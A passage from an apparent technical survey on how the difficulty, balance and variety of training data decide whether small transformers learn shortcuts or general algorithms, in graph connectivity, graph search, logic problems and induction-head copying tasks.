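The pull would be infinite at a score of exactly zero, so Ye and colleagues set a small positive minimum for φ. In general, a connected pair exerts a very strong pull while the network fails to detect it and almost none once the network detects it.

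A force on a score changes a weight only if that weight affects the score. Write D for the amount by which a pair's score rises when a link-counting weight b rises by one unit. The gradient for b adds up force times D over all pairs:

∂loss/∂b = α · [sum of D over disconnected pairs − sum of D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs]

If the bracket is negative, training raises b. If it is positive, training lowers b, to zero if it stays positive.

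The same formula applies to the edge-following weights, but for them D is zero for most of the pairs that matter. Without a link-counting part, these weights don't affect the scores of disconnected pairs, so no disconnected pair pushes them down. They also don't affect the scores of connected pairs beyond the network's reach, which stay at exactly zero however large the weights grow. Such a pair may exert a force of thousands, but multiplying it by a D of zero leaves no effect on these weights. The link-counting part does raise the pair's score, so it receives the whole force.

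### Two triangles and a path, again

The two six-node graphs from the first section, a path and a pair of triangles, illustrate this. Suppose a one-layer network, which can reach three links, has a single link-counting weight b in the block that compares links with links. The edge-following part gives a score of zero to the three pairs of nodes in the path that are more than three links apart. The link-counting part gives the two ends of the path a score of about 2.3b, and two nodes in different triangles a score of 6b.

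Suppose the training data contain the path and the two triangles in equal numbers, and the network already gives such high scores to all the pairs it can reach that they no longer affect b. The three distant pairs in the path raise b, and the nine pairs that lie across the two triangles lower it. These effects cancel at b ≈ 0.05, where the network gives the ends of the path an 11% chance of being connected, the other two distant pairs about 17%, and pairs in different triangles 26%. The unconnected pairs score higher than the connected pairs that raised b, because nodes in a triangle have more links than the ends of a path.

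If we remove the path from the training data, nothing raises b, and training lowers it to zero. If we keep one path for every hundred pairs of triangles, b settles about a hundred times lower than in the equal mixture, and the false score across the triangles is about 0.003. In this small example, the shortcut's strength rises with the share of too-hard graphs, without a tipping point.

### An early phase that feeds both parts

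Ye and colleagues tracked the two parts through training in a one-layer network. They used 4,096 random eight-node graphs with a link probability of 0.2 and measured each part's share of the weight matrix's squared size.

The edge-following and link-counting shares both grew over roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. At that stage the network gives low scores to nearly all pairs, so even neighbouring nodes produce a strong training signal to raise scores, and either part can grow in response. The bracket in the formula for b is negative, and the shortcut grows almost unopposed. Once the easy pairs have high scores, they stop adding to this signal. Whether the shortcut grows then depends on the balance between disconnected pairs, which weaken it, and connected pairs that the network still scores too low, which strengthen it. In the experiment, the edge-following share kept rising from then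 on, while the link-counting share fell, but not to zero, because some training graphs had diameters above 3.

The early growth of a shortcut therefore doesn't determine whether the network keeps it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a different task, where a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in a chosen share of the training examples. Once a network had fitted those examples, the others dominated the gradient and could dislodge the shortcut, but only if the network had enough capacity. When the cue held for at least 70% of the examples, one-layer networks kept following it through all 15,000 passes over the data and scored between 1% and 20% on examples where it was wrong. Those examples produced a large gradient, but the one-layer networks could not use it to learn a better solution.

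For graph connectivity, Ye and colleagues also analysed the points where training can come to rest, assuming a small penalty on large weights. They proved that the link-counting weights are exactly zero at any such point where the total push from disconnected pairs exceeds the total pull from connected ones. The penalty helps to break ties, but the data mostly determine the outcome. Their penalty treats the shortcut and structured parts of the model alike, whereas *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), which splits a model in a similar way, requires a penalty that restrains the shortcut more strongly than the structured part.

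### Why a minority of hard graphs is enough

The formula Ye and colleagues derive weights each pair by its force, and a missed connection can count as much as a hundred or more disconnected pairs. The formula therefore doesn't support their summary that the outcome depends on whether "most" training examples are within capacity.

The networks that originally failed had been trained on random graphs with 20 nodes and a link probability of 0.08. Counting the possible long paths shows that fewer than one such graph in five has a diameter above 9. Fewer than one pair of nodes in 700 is connected but too far apart for a two-layer network to detect the connection. Most of the training examples were therefore within the networks' capacity by either measure, yet the networks still failed on chains and cliques.

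The push against the shortcut is also weak on these graphs because most disconnected pairs include a node from a small fragment, with few links or none. The link-counting part gives such pairs low scores, and the push is weak when D is low. By contrast, in a graph made of two equal chains or two equal cliques, 100 of the 190 pairs are disconnected, and both nodes of such a pair have about as many links as any other node. In the cliques, every node has nine links, compared with an average of 1.5 in training. A link-counting part that does little harm on random graphs can therefore do a great deal of harm on two chains or cliques.

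Ye and colleagues prove that a graph beyond the network's capacity strengthens the link-counting part if the graph is connected, because it then has no disconnected pairs to weaken that part. Only about one in a hundred of their 20-node training graphs is connected. For the rest, whether the link-counting part strengthens or weakens depends on the balance in the formula, which the theorem takes as a condition and does not derive from the link probability. The theory therefore explains how too-hard graphs can favour a shortcut, but does not predict how strong the shortcut will be for a given set of training graphs.

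### Training only on graphs within reach

To prevent the shortcut, the theory suggests removing the graphs that the network cannot solve. Ye and colleagues repeated the one-layer experiment using only graphs of diameter at most 3. The link-counting part no longer grew, and the edge-following part came to account for nearly all the weights.

The same filter also helped the standard two-layer transformers that had failed at the start, although the proofs do not cover these networks. A standard transformer trained on random 20-node graphs of diameter at most 9 succeeded on pairs of chains up to ten nodes long, while one trained on unfiltered graphs still failed. The filtered data also improved performance on pairs of cliques.

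This is the best evidence for the account, partly because the filter removes the training graphs that most resemble the test graphs. A random graph with a diameter above 9 contains a long, thin chain of nodes. If the networks had failed on chains only because chains were unfamiliar, removing these graphs should have made their performance on chains worse.

The filter need not remove every graph that is too hard. Ye and colleagues trained networks on different mixtures of graphs within and beyond capacity, then tested them on chains. The networks were still perfect with a small share of too-hard graphs, and remained so as long as the edge-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights. The simplified network counts any score above zero as a connection, so even a tiny link-counting part should produce false connections. One likely reason it did not is that the experiments allowed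 negative weights, which can cancel small false scores.

### Why the filter must not be too strict

Training graphs can be too easy as well as too hard. Ye and colleagues tested one-layer networks, whose capacity is 3, on pairs of short chains. Networks trained on graphs of diameter at most 2 handled chains of length 2 but failed on chains of length 3, while networks trained on graphs of diameter up to 4 had trouble with both. A diameter limit of exactly 3 gave the best results overall, and it worked for link probabilities from 0.1 to about 0.3.

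The proofs do not explain why graphs exactly at capacity are necessary. Removing the link-counting part guarantees that the network never connects separate pieces, but reaching as far as its depth allows also requires edge-following weights in the right blocks. A one-layer network can reach two links by comparing the identity half of one node's vector with the link half of another's, but reaching three requires comparing the link halves of both. If no training graph has a diameter of 3, no example depends on that last comparison, and training may leave it weak or let negative weights cancel it. Ye and colleagues instead attribute the failure to transformers' general difficulty with inputs longer than those in training.

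This finding also bears on their failed attempts to fix the problem with more layers. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27 links, and no 20-node graph can have a diameter above 19, so none of its training graphs exceed its capacity. By the basic argument it should have learned the algorithm, but it did not. Ye and colleagues point to the lack of at-capacity graphs, since 20 nodes are too few to build one for three layers. This can only be part of the explanation, because the one-layer networks trained below capacity still succeeded on chains as long as the longest paths in their training data. The 20-node training graphs included some with paths of nine links or more, so the three-layer networks should likewise have handled ten-node chains. Something other than too-hard examples must have contributed, and the theory does not account for it.

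### A second analysis with a different loss

Several of these results could depend on the set-up, especially on a loss that lets a single missed connection have a very large effect on training. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion using squared error instead. They trained a looped transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, on the same task.

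As in the earlier analysis, random numbering of the nodes reduces the weights to a few numbers. In this case only one of them affects the output. It determines how much of the information about the graph survives each loop, and how much gives way to a uniform value that is the same for every pair of nodes. The uniform value is an even cruder global shortcut than link counting, because it treats all nodes as connected to one another to the same degree. After training with K loops, the share of graph information in the output is

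κ / (κ + δ)

Here κ is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph beyond the first, and δ is the average error that would remain if the network only passed information along links for 3ᴷ steps. Graphs in several pieces increase the error from the uniform value and keep the share high. Graphs that the network cannot finish in K loops increase δ and lower the share. The shortcut grows steadily with δ, as in the example of the triangles and the path, with no sudden change when half of the graphs are too hard.

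Even a small amount of the shortcut can do harm later, because every further loop compounds it. If κ is 1 and δ is 0.01, the formula gives a 99% share of graph information with two training loops. The share falls to 91% if we run the trained network for four loops, and to 40% if we run it for six. Yang and colleagues observed this effect in trained networks. They trained one network with three loops on paths of four nodes, and it solved paths of sixteen nodes when they ran it for six loops. It missed true connections when run for too few loops and added false ones when run for too many.

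They also worked out the effect of rare, harder graphs in the training data. If these occur with a probability of at most ε, the number of additional loops that their theorem guarantees to be safe can grow no faster than log(1/ε). Doubling that number could then mean cutting the share of hard graphs from 1% to 0.01%. The tolerance may look tighter here than in the chain tests of Ye and colleagues because extending the network beyond its training is a stricter demand than solving graphs within its normal capacity.

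The looped networks also suggest one possible reason why extra depth did not help. More training loops make δ smaller, so the best possible solution improves. But if the network is even slightly biased towards the uniform value at the start, more loops multiply that bias until almost no graph information reaches the output and the gradient nearly vanishes. From one such starting point, networks with up to four loops trained well, while those with six and eight loops stayed close to their initial loss. Starting closer to pure edge-following solved the problem. It is unknown whether the same effect occurs in ordinary three-layer transformers.

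This second analysis supports the direction of the effect, but Yang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between filtered and unfiltered data in standard transformers, and no other group appears to have done so. Yang and colleagues' proofs also assume positive starting weights, simplified attention and the same symmetry under renumbering.

### How far the argument extends

The proofs rely most heavily on the assumption that weights are non-negative. Under this assumption, raising a link-counting weight can never lower a score, so the direction of each force is predictable. The experiments did not impose this restriction and still broadly matched the predictions, so it seems to be more a mathematical convenience than a condition for the effect. However, the experiments used small networks on one task.

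The argument also assumes that link counts predict connectivity. They do in Erdős–Rényi graphs, the only kind that Ye and colleagues used for training. If every node in the data had the same number of links, link counts would carry no information about which nodes are connected, although a uniform guess could still lower the loss on distant pairs. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026) tested similar statistics on a different graph task, with a different family of graphs. It gave a simple linear model only the number of nodes, the number of links and five summaries of the link counts in each graph. This model had a lower error than two trained graph networks at all five sizes of training set. The result shows that a global shortcut was available in those data, but not that the graph networks used it.

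Results on other graph families also suggest that too-hard examples are only one cause of failure. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained transformers directly on grids and on sets of disconnected chains. They became nearly perfect on grids but did not generalise on chains, where their test loss kept rising during training. The paper's explanation is that the nodes of a grid can be placed in a space of few dimensions so that their positions reveal which ones are connected, while separate chains have no equally simple arrangement. The set-up differs enough from that of Ye and colleagues that both explanations could be right. But if training on chains does not reliably teach a transformer to solve chains, success on the chain test depends on more than the absence of long paths in the data.

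Studies of related tasks have also found that the choice of training examples matters. For example, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that small transformers can learn to search a graph if the training distribution is right.

### When nobody knows the capacity

The filter requires two numbers, the difficulty of each example and the capacity of the network. Both are easy to get for connectivity. A program that labels the training graphs already has to work out which nodes are connected, and it can record the distances between them with little extra computation. The capacity follows from the number of layers.

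Few other tasks have an exact formula for capacity, but one can still measure the limit by training a network and recording where its accuracy drops, as Ye and colleagues did. That worked because distance in a graph is an unambiguous scale of difficulty. A word problem or a programming task has no agreed number of steps, and two correct solutions may differ greatly in length. In reinforcement learning of language models, trainers often judge difficulty by the current model's success rate, but a low rate can also mean that the model has not yet learned something within its capacity.

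If the capacity estimate is too high, the training data include examples that strengthen the shortcut, and if it is too low, the filter removes the examples at the network's capacity, so the network may learn a method that works only over short distances. In the one-layer experiments, where the capacity was 3, limits of 2 and 4 both gave worse results than a limit of 3. A small share of too-hard examples did no visible harm in those networks, so when the capacity is uncertain, it is probably better to set the limit slightly high and keep the hardest examples rare than to set it too low.

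## What happens when hard examples are rare or side statistics reveal the answer

A network can also learn a shortcut when every training example is within its capacity. This can happen if examples that need many steps are so rare that a method for the easy ones makes almost no mistakes, or if a simple count, such as the number of statements in a logic problem, predicts the answer well enough to replace the reasoning. Experiments on graphs and on logic problems show these two causes.

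### Measuring how far ahead a network must look

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with one-way links and no loops. Each example gives the links, a start node and a goal node. The network has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal, and such a path always exists.

The distance to the goal is a poor measure of difficulty in this task. If only one link leaves the start, the next node is obvious even when the goal is fifty links away. Saparov and colleagues therefore use the lookahead, which they define from the path P to the goal and the paths S₁, S₂ and so on that leave the start and share no other node with P:

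L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

Here |P| is the number of links in P. A search can stop once it has reached the goal or come to the end of every wrong branch, and L is the number of steps this takes.

In one example, the links are 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The correct path, 8→3→6, and the wrong branch, 8→4→1, both have two links, so the lookahead is 2. A network that searches only one link ahead reaches nodes 3 and 4 but cannot determine which leads to the goal. Without the link 4→1, node 4 would be a dead end and the lookahead would be 1. A large lookahead therefore requires a long correct branch and a long wrong branch from the same node, which random graphs seldom contain.

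### Three ways to generate the graphs

Saparov and colleagues compared three training distributions:

- The naive distribution adapts Erdős–Rényi random graphs. It puts the nodes in order and links each one from between one and four earlier nodes, then picks a random start and goal with a path between them. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, larger values become exponentially rarer, and values above 6 practically never occur.
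- The star distribution places the start at the centre of several chains of equal length, with the goal at the end of one of them. The number and length of the chains vary uniformly.
- The balanced distribution picks the lookahead first, with every value equally likely. It builds a chain of that many links from the start to the goal and adds wrong branches that are at least as long.

Without further changes, the start of a balanced graph would be the only node with no incoming link, and every other node would have exactly one. To avoid these giveaways, the generator adds a chain that leads into the start. It also adds extra nodes with random links, which give a few nodes many links. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers.

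### Accuracy by lookahead

The networks had six layers and trained on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes, generated during training. Graphs of this size allow a lookahead of at most 20. One extra network trained only on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12. The table gives percent accuracy on new graphs, and the columns for single lookaheads use balanced graphs.

| Training graphs | Naive graphs | Star graphs | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
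|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

The network trained on naive graphs was 99% accurate on graphs of the same kind, but its accuracy collapsed between lookahead 4 and 5. Beyond lookahead 4 it was probably just guessing which branch to take. Its accuracy later rose, but guessing also succeeds more often at larger lookaheads because fewer long branches fit into 41 nodes. If every number of branches that fits is equally likely, guessing would be right about 25% of the time at lookahead 5, 36% at 9, 42% at 11 and 50% from 14 upwards. The network scored 26%, 36%, 43% and about 50%.

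A network with the same six layers learned to look 20 steps ahead from balanced data, so depth was not the obstacle. The training data also included some of the harder graphs. A lookahead that occurs once in 100,000 graphs would still appear almost 9,000 times in 883 million, but only about one training batch in a hundred would contain it. The experiment does not show whether training on more graphs would have helped if the harder ones had stayed equally rare.

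These scores also don't show whether the network learned to search up to about four links ahead, which would be an algorithmic solution within that limit, or relied on clues that work when the goal is close.

The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also worked on slightly longer ones. It scored 99% at 13, 96% at 14, 84% at 15 and 67% at 16, and was guessing from 17 onward. The range of the training data limited the learned method more than the network's depth did, as with the one-layer networks that Ye and colleagues trained on graphs below the networks' capacity.

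Star graphs show that making hard examples common isn't enough. A network trained on star graphs, which include many long lookaheads, did well on balanced graphs but got only 65% of naive graphs right. One possible reason is that every node in a star, apart from the centre, has exactly one incoming link, so a search backwards from the goal never has more than one link to follow. In naive graphs, about three nodes in eight have several incoming links. Saparov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

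Tests made from random graphs, like naive training data, contain few hard examples. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues examined the hardest part of NLGraph, a benchmark of random graphs for language models. The graphs in that part have at least 26 nodes but so many links that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, found a correct path in 99% of them. On new graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, its accuracy fell abruptly to zero, as did that of the other models tested on the full range. Those models are now old, but the problem with the benchmark doesn't depend on the model. Rameshkumar and colleagues also found that large real-world graphs consist mostly of easy cases with a long tail of hard ones, so data collected without regard to difficulty would tend to resemble the naive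 distribution.

### Larger graphs and larger models

Search remained hard to learn on larger graphs even with balanced data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts for each size. The share that learned the task within 236 million examples dropped towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached an early plateau sooner but were not consistently faster at getting from there to the full solution.

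The network needed fewer layers when it wrote down its search one node at a time, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. This is consistent with Ma and Sojoudi's proof that gradient descent can learn such a search, because the proof assumes that the first layer is fixed in advance and the training data are specially chosen.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that increasing model size would probably not produce robust search, but left open whether much larger models or a different training procedure might. Later work from the same group found that both model size and training procedure matter. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, taught language models already trained on ordinary text to choose the next step of a proof without writing intermediate steps. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters,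 reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 128, even when its training data covered the whole range from the start.

With lookaheads up to 256, the same approach stalled at about 45% accuracy. It reached 98% when the researchers raised the maximum lookahead by eight at a time and moved on only after the model had mastered each stage. The deepest of these problems have only two branches, so random guessing gets half of them right, and 45% is weak evidence that the model was doing any long search.

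Model size also helped in this setting. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues estimated maximum lookaheads of 51, 82 and 235 by extrapolating from curves that flatten as training continues. Earlier training on text helped too. With the same amount of computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lookahead of 63 when it started from its trained weights, but only 23 from random ones. The finding that size does not help therefore seems to apply to small transformers trained from scratch, not to language models in general.

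### What the balanced graphs changed

The balanced distribution makes hard examples common, removes some clues to the answer, and includes easy examples alongside hard ones. Its success does not show which of these changes was necessary.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) emphasises the role of easy examples. Xu and colleagues trained each network on star graphs of a single fixed depth, so hard examples were plentiful and the equal branches offered no local clue to the answer. A small transformer learned to search three steps but not four, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached only five. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the mixture of lookaheads in Saparov and colleagues' data as an implicit curriculum, in which a network learns a step on shallow problems and repeats it on deeper ones.

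Frydenlund makes a related argument in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) about a version of the star task in which the model writes out the whole path. During training, the model receives the correct previous node at every position, so it can predict every node after the first by looking up a single link. It learns this shortcut and guesses the first node, the only one that requires a search.

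Frydenlund made the task learnable without blocking the shortcut, for example by mixing chains of different lengths or sometimes placing the goal partway along a chain. Both changes add smaller versions of the same search problem. Frydenlund suspects that shortcuts result from the difficulty more than they cause it, and that balanced graphs help partly by breaking the search into learnable parts. But these methods stopped working as the graphs grew, so they don't explain why larger graphs are harder.

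### A logic task with plenty of hard examples

A path through a one-way graph corresponds to a proof in which every rule has a single premise, such as "if Alice has fur, then Alice sheds". *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied a slightly richer task, SimpleLogic, in which rules have up to three premises. A typical problem states that Alice is tense, gives rules such as "if tense, then fine", and asks whether Alice is hurt. The answer is true if the facts and rules prove that she is, and false otherwise.

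Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and a proof depth from 0 to 6. The adjectives carry no meaning, and every sentence follows a fixed template, so the network needs no knowledge of the world. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, by hand so that each layer carries out one round of deduction. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, so BERT has the capacity to solve all the problems in the task.

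Choosing uniformly from all possible problems would have given a very lopsided sample. Large problems have so many more possible combinations of rules that over 99.99% of the sample would have had 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- Rule-Priority sampling chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out the answer.
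- Label-Priority sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true, and then draws facts and rules that agree with this choice.

Both methods can produce any problem in the task. Each dataset contained 80,000 problems at every depth, so hard problems were not rare. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
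| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

BERT did well on new problems generated by the method used in training and much worse on problems generated by the other method. Training on both closed that gap, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55% when Label-Priority sampling was changed slightly to produce more alternative proofs. The rules of logic are the same in all these datasets, so BERT must have learned something that depends on how the problems were generated.

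### How a count of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what they call statistical features, simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so the answer tends to be "true" more often in problems with more rules.

We can calculate the effect exactly in a tiny version of the task. Suppose there are three statements, A, B and C, where A is a fact and the question is whether C follows. There are six possible rules with one premise: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. C is provable if the problem includes A→C, or both A→B and B→C.

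| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets that prove C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally likely, answering "true" whenever there are at least three rules is right 85% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "true". This shortcut ignores the content of the rules, so it is another global shortcut, like counting links in a graph.

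The number of rules also helps predict the answer in the full task. Among Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of the answers are true. More facts also make a true answer more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, because a rule applies only when all its premises hold. The strength of these correlations depends on the sampling method, so a network that relies on them does badly when the method changes.

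### Removing one statistic at a time

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced Rule-Priority dataset. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until half the answers were true, while keeping each number of rules as common as before. At depth 6, the original BERT scored 95.5% on ordinary problems and 88.3% on balanced ones. A BERT trained on balanced problems scored 97.0% on ordinary problems and 94.4% on balanced ones. Both networks did somewhat worse on balanced problems, but the original BERT's larger drop suggests that it relied on the number of rules.

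Balancing also raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems of depth 6, from 57.3% to 68.1%. This closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99% that BERT reached when trained on Label-Priority problems, so the number of rules explained only a small part of the failure.

Removing the other statistical features in the same way soon requires generating far more problems. If a share q of the problems with a given count have the rarer answer, balancing the answers without making that count rarer takes 1/(2q) times as many problems. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are true, so balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many. Among those whose average rule length also falls in a narrow range, 97.5% are true, and balancing takes 20 times as many. If the problems must also have exactly 58 rules, the figures rise to 99.1% and 55.6 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that statistical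 features are inherent in logical reasoning, that nobody can list them all, and that removing them jointly is computationally infeasible.

### Whether the leaks can be removed

The tiny example partly supports this conclusion. With five or six rules, C is always provable, so sampling cannot balance the answers, and the only fix is to leave those problems out. With four rules, the answers can be balanced, but even then, answering "true" whenever at least one rule leads to C would be right 75% of the time.

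However, the estimate of the computation required applies only to a procedure that generates problems at random and throws most of them away. *RobustLR* (2022), a test of logical reasoning, uses an approach that takes less computation: for each set of facts and rules, it includes similar numbers of statements with each answer. If exactly half the questions about every set had the answer "true", the number of facts, the number of rules and their average length would all stop predicting the answer at once, because they are the same for every question about a set. Clues that involve the question itself, such as how many rules lead to the queried statement, would remain.

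Changing the form of the answer can also remove clues. In Saparov and colleagues' graph search task, the answer is a node, and the nodes are numbered at random. The total number of links therefore cannot make one node a more likely answer than another, the way the number of rules makes "true" more likely than "false".

Even the balanced graphs leak some information about the answer through branch length. The correct branch has exactly L links, while a wrong one has L or L + 1 with equal probability if there are nodes to spare. With two branches and no other links, a model that chose the shorter branch and guessed when they were equal would be right 75% of the time. This leak probably does little harm, because measuring the branches takes about as much search as finding the goal. Balanced data may therefore work even if some revealing statistics remain, provided that they are no easier to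 compute than the correct answer.

However, Saparov and colleagues' networks trained on roughly 1,500 times as many different examples as BERT, so the amount of data may explain part of their success. Even a carefully designed dataset can also contain an easy clue to the answers. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of generated logic problems, reports that a simple rule based on surface wording answers 71.8% of its questions correctly, which beats seven of the ten models it tested. Removing the clue increased GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B from 24.2 to 34.1 points, because the clue had mostly helped weaker models.

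Good scores on several distributions do not prove that a network has learned the algorithm either. BERT passed tests from both of its training distributions but failed on a slight variation of one. Saparov and colleagues' best network did well on all three kinds of graph, including two it had not trained on, but it could still do poorly on a fourth. They therefore also examined the network's internal computations for evidence of a search algorithm.

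## How variety in the data decides between position, memory and a general rule

Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs changed how often hard examples appear. The number of different forms the examples take also matters, even when every example is easy and the shortcut never gives a wrong answer in training. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed such a task, in which a network has to repeat a token from earlier in its input.

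### Copying from the middle

Each input contains a special token, the trigger, in two places. The second trigger ends the input, and the network must output the token that followed the first. With a star as the trigger, the right answer to

k m p ★ d r f s ★

is d. An induction head solves this task in general. It is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, wherever that occurrence is.

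In Kawata and colleagues' training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number, the gap, is ℓ, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at position ℓ + 2, exactly in the middle. In the example, ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can therefore get every training example right by copying the middle token, without looking for the first trigger at all. This positional shortcut fails as soon as the two gaps differ. In

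k ★ d m p r f s ★

the answer is still d, but the middle token is p.

Counting links in a graph gives some wrong answers on the training data, and training weakens the mechanism because of them. The positional shortcut gives no wrong answers on those data, so they contain no evidence against it. The mechanism the network ends up using depends on how quickly training strengthens each one.

### Two terms in the attention matrix

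An ordinary transformer needs two layers for an induction head. The first attaches to each token the identity of the token before it, and the second searches for a match. Kawata and colleagues need only one layer because each token's input vector already records its predecessor's identity, along with its own identity and position. All weights start at zero. Training takes one large gradient step on the weights that turn attended tokens into an output, then one on the matrix that determines where the network attends.

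After that step, the attention matrix holds a mixture of associations. A positional association links the position of the second trigger to the middle position, for example 9 to 5. An induction association links the trigger to any token that comes right after the same trigger. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, and T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3, their strengths are proportional to:

- q_ℓ / T(ℓ) for the positional association that belongs to gap ℓ;
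- the sum of q_ℓ / T(ℓ) over all gaps for the induction association.

The division by T(ℓ) arises because attention starts out spread evenly over all T tokens, so each token in a long sequence has little influence on the output. The sum favours the induction head because every sequence strengthens the induction association, while each gap needs its own positional association (9 to 5, 11 to 6, 13 to 7), which only sequences with that gap strengthen.

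On a test sequence with unequal gaps, the two associations favour different tokens, and the stronger one wins. Kawata and colleagues therefore compare the strongest positional association with the induction association. Since T(ℓ) grows in step with ℓ, they replace one with the other and define the max-sum ratio:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

If every training sequence has a gap of 3, the top and bottom are both 1/3, so R = 1. If the gaps 3 to 8 are equally likely, the common factor of 1/6 cancels, which leaves

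R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27

Using the exact positions 9, 11 and so on up to 19 in place of the gaps would give 0.24.

Having more triggers also favors position over induction. If each sequence uses one of n possible trigger tokens, each trigger's induction association receives only 1/n of the training signal, while all triggers share the same positional associations. With two triggers and a single gap of 3, the positional association has strength 0.111 and the induction association 0.056, so the network copies the middle token. With gaps from 3 to 8, the strongest positional association falls to 0.019 and induction only to 0.038, so the network uses induction instead. Kawata and colleagues trained networks on these two distributions, and their attention matrices showed the same reversal.

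The network should therefore learn the induction head when R is below roughly 1/n. Kawata and colleagues proved a version of this for unlimited training data, with two thresholds that are both proportional to 1/n. Below the lower threshold, the network answers correctly for every pair of gaps that fits the maximum input length. Above the upper one, it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. The theorem does not cover ratios in between or give a numerical value for either threshold. A similar result holds for finite data if there are enough sequences.

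### Why longer gaps help

Each gap contributes to the max-sum ratio in proportion to q_ℓ / ℓ, so the ratio depends on more than the number of different gaps. Short gaps produce the strongest positional associations, so a wide distribution that includes them can still have a high ratio.

| Gaps in training | Number of different gaps | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 10, equally likely | 10 | 0.34 |
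| 3 to 8, equally likely | 6 | 0.27 |
| 20 to 25, equally likely | 6 | 0.19 |
| 1 to 10, likelihood proportional to length | 10 | 0.10 |

Widening a distribution that starts at 1 lowers the ratio very slowly, roughly as 1/log K, where K is the number of gaps. Suppose there are ten triggers and the ratio has to fall to 0.1. With equally likely gaps, a range starting at 1 would have to extend to 12,367, while a range starting at 10 would only have to extend to 26.

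Longer sequences take more computation, however, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues worked out which distribution brings the ratio down to 1/n with the least computation. It uses only the gaps from 1 to n and makes each one's probability proportional to its length, so that all the positional associations are equally weak. The last row of the table shows this distribution for ten triggers. Its average squared gap is 55, compared with 348 for equally likely gaps from 10 to 26, so it needs about a sixth of the computation per sequence. The calculation doesn't include how many sequences the network needs, which could change the best choice.

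### Experiments with one and three layers

Kawata and colleagues tested the one-layer network on ranges of gaps between 3 and 15. Each network was trained on 8,192 sequences with equal gaps, then tested on 1,024 sequences in which the first trigger had moved. Accuracy tended to rise with the maximum gap, and the network needed a wider range to succeed when there were more triggers, as the theory predicts.

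The wrong answers also fit the theory. Networks trained on narrow ranges often output the middle token. Another common error was to output the token at the position where the answer appears in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger was. This second error comes from an association between the trigger's identity and a fixed position, which the simplified formulas above leave out. Both errors became rarer as the range widened.

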